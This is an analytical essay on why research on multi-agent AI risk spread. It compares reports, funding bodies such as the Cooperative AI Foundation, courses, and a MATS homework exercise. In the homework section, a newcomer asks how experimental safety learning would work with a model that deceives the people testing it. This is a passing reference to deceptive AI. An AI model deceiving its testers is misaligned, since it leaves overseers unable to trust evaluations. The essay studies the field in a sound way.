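Lewis Hammond and colleagues write that researchers had neglected multi-agent risks because groups of advanced agents were still rare and even a single agent presented many unsolved problems. In a talk about the report, given while he was still working on it, Hammond argued that advanced multi-agent systems were coming soon and that too few people were working on their risks. The talk shows how he made the case, though his listeners may have accepted it for other reasons.

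The earlier writers also argued that the time was right for their work, as anyone proposing a research programme has an incentive to do. Manheim called multi-agent failures a present problem, citing finance, but conceded that they had so far caused little disruption. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to start early because AI systems might otherwise settle into poor conventions that would be hard to change.

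By 2025, readers could use language-model agents themselves, which helps explain the reception of the 2025 report. It does not explain the reception of the 2021 roadmap, which became a course before such agents were in wide use. The Hugging Face breach cannot explain the $10 million fund, because the fund opened a month before the breach.

### The mathematicians

Wolfram Barfuss led the 2025 report's section on destabilising dynamics. Georgios Piliouras, who had shown with Leonardos how exploration can ruin cooperation, advised on it. The Anh Han co-led the section on selection pressures. Without such specialists, the report would probably have contained less about chaos and evolution.

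This explains what was in the report better than why people listened to it. The backers of the $10 million fund excluded most of the existing theory, and the Center for AI Safety taught complex systems to hundreds of students without the mathematics of learning agents.

The foundation's money may also partly explain why the mathematics was available, since the foundation had funded Barfuss's research before the report came out.

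### What an organisation adds

Manheim's paper shows that funding an author does not by itself bring other researchers to a subject. A grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, paid for much of his work and helped him finish the paper. He also thanked a colleague, Roman Yampolskiy, for encouraging him to write and revise it "despite setbacks".

The Cooperative AI Foundation did much more to bring people in. Hammond ended his talk by telling researchers that the foundation had just opened a round of grants, which could fund work on the risks he had described, and he invited anyone who wanted funding to speak to him. He also mentioned a summer school, plans for postdoctoral fellowships, and a contest in which language models would negotiate.

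The foundation also shared the ideas before the report was published. In 2023 its researchers had preliminary discussions with what became the UK AI Security Institute, and Hammond said they were about to propose multi-agent tests to it. That year the foundation and Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a hackathon that produced some of the material for the case studies. The team presented early versions of the report at a NeurIPS workshop, the Future of Life Institute and several training programmes.

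The Center for AI Safety likewise turned the 2021 roadmap into lectures, assignments and courses that it ran repeatedly. A course brings in another group of students every term, while a forum post or conference paper has to keep attracting new readers.

Having an organisation is therefore the best of the five explanations, because it describes the steps by which ideas reached people and not just a feature that the successful works shared. But existing support may also have led to the organisations, since people tend to found them around ideas that already have support. Dafoe and colleagues' proposal came first, and their standing may have attracted the money.

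The comparison can't settle which of the five explanations are right, because it covers only six works, and the last three share several features. Some people also appear in more than one work, so the works aren't independent. The sample leaves out forgotten papers, some of which may have had famous authors and ready research directions. Better evidence might come from the foundation's PhD fellowships, which have far more applicants than places. If applicants who narrowly missed a place went on to study multi-agent risk as often as those who narrowly gained one, the money made little difference.

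### A homework exercise

Kay's *SERI MATS* shows how the 2022 posts reached one newcomer. MATS is a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and in this document Kay answers a set of problems listed under Dan Hendrycks's name. The first problem was to read and summarise two of the posts, including the one on complex systems, with bonus points for "substantive discussion or disagreements".

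Hendrycks may have used these problems to choose applicants, but Kay's document does not call them an application, and they could equally have been an exercise for people already on the programme. The document is good evidence that at least one newcomer had to engage with the argument, but it does not show how many others did.

Kay summarised the posts accurately and was impressed by the claim that Gall had anticipated mesa-optimisation. Kay also made some sound criticisms. Woodside and Hendrycks had called safety culture the most important indirect factor mainly on Leveson's authority, and Kay wanted a survey of experts or other data. Kay doubted that safety culture was separate from the size of a safety team or its budget, and asked how learning by experiment would work with a model that deceives the people testing it.

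For another problem, Kay had to criticise a prominent piece of alignment research and chose the paper that introduced mesa-optimisation. Kay suggested that its authors could have found mesa-optimisation through complex systems theory, because systems often distort a goal when they divide it into parts. Kay, a newcomer, had taken an idea from the exercise and used it elsewhere, which counts as uptake at the level of argument. Kay did not use any of complexity science's models, but the exercise hadn't asked for them.

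### Did the ideas spread because they asked for little?

People may also have accepted these ideas because they didn't have to give anything up to do so. Dafoe and colleagues listed safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness as worthwhile goals, and recommended that cooperation "be added to this list". They left the problem of aligning a machine with its owner to other researchers, and studied cases with several owners whose interests all count. Hammond and colleagues hoped their report would "complement" earlier research. Under the 2021 roadmap, a machine learning researcher could work on systemic safety by training a malware detector.

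Later papers repeated the 2025 report's list of seven risk factors, and students learned the hallmarks of complex systems, but few people began using the equations. The 2022 posts, which said safety researchers were asking the wrong question about their projects, met more resistance.

But some of the earlier works were undemanding too. Manheim extended an existing classification of single-agent failures, and Critch and Krueger declined to rank their research directions or say that existential safety should come before other goals. Maas asked for more, since he thought people could not remove the risk of normal accidents without giving up many of AI's benefits. Dafoe and colleagues had more influence than any of them, even though they wanted researchers to move away from the games that had produced some of AI's most famous successes.

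The modest demands help explain why the ideas spread mostly as vocabulary and argument, but they don't explain why the later works had more effect than the earlier ones. The $10 million fund will be a harder test, because many of its applicants will have to change their methods to get the money.
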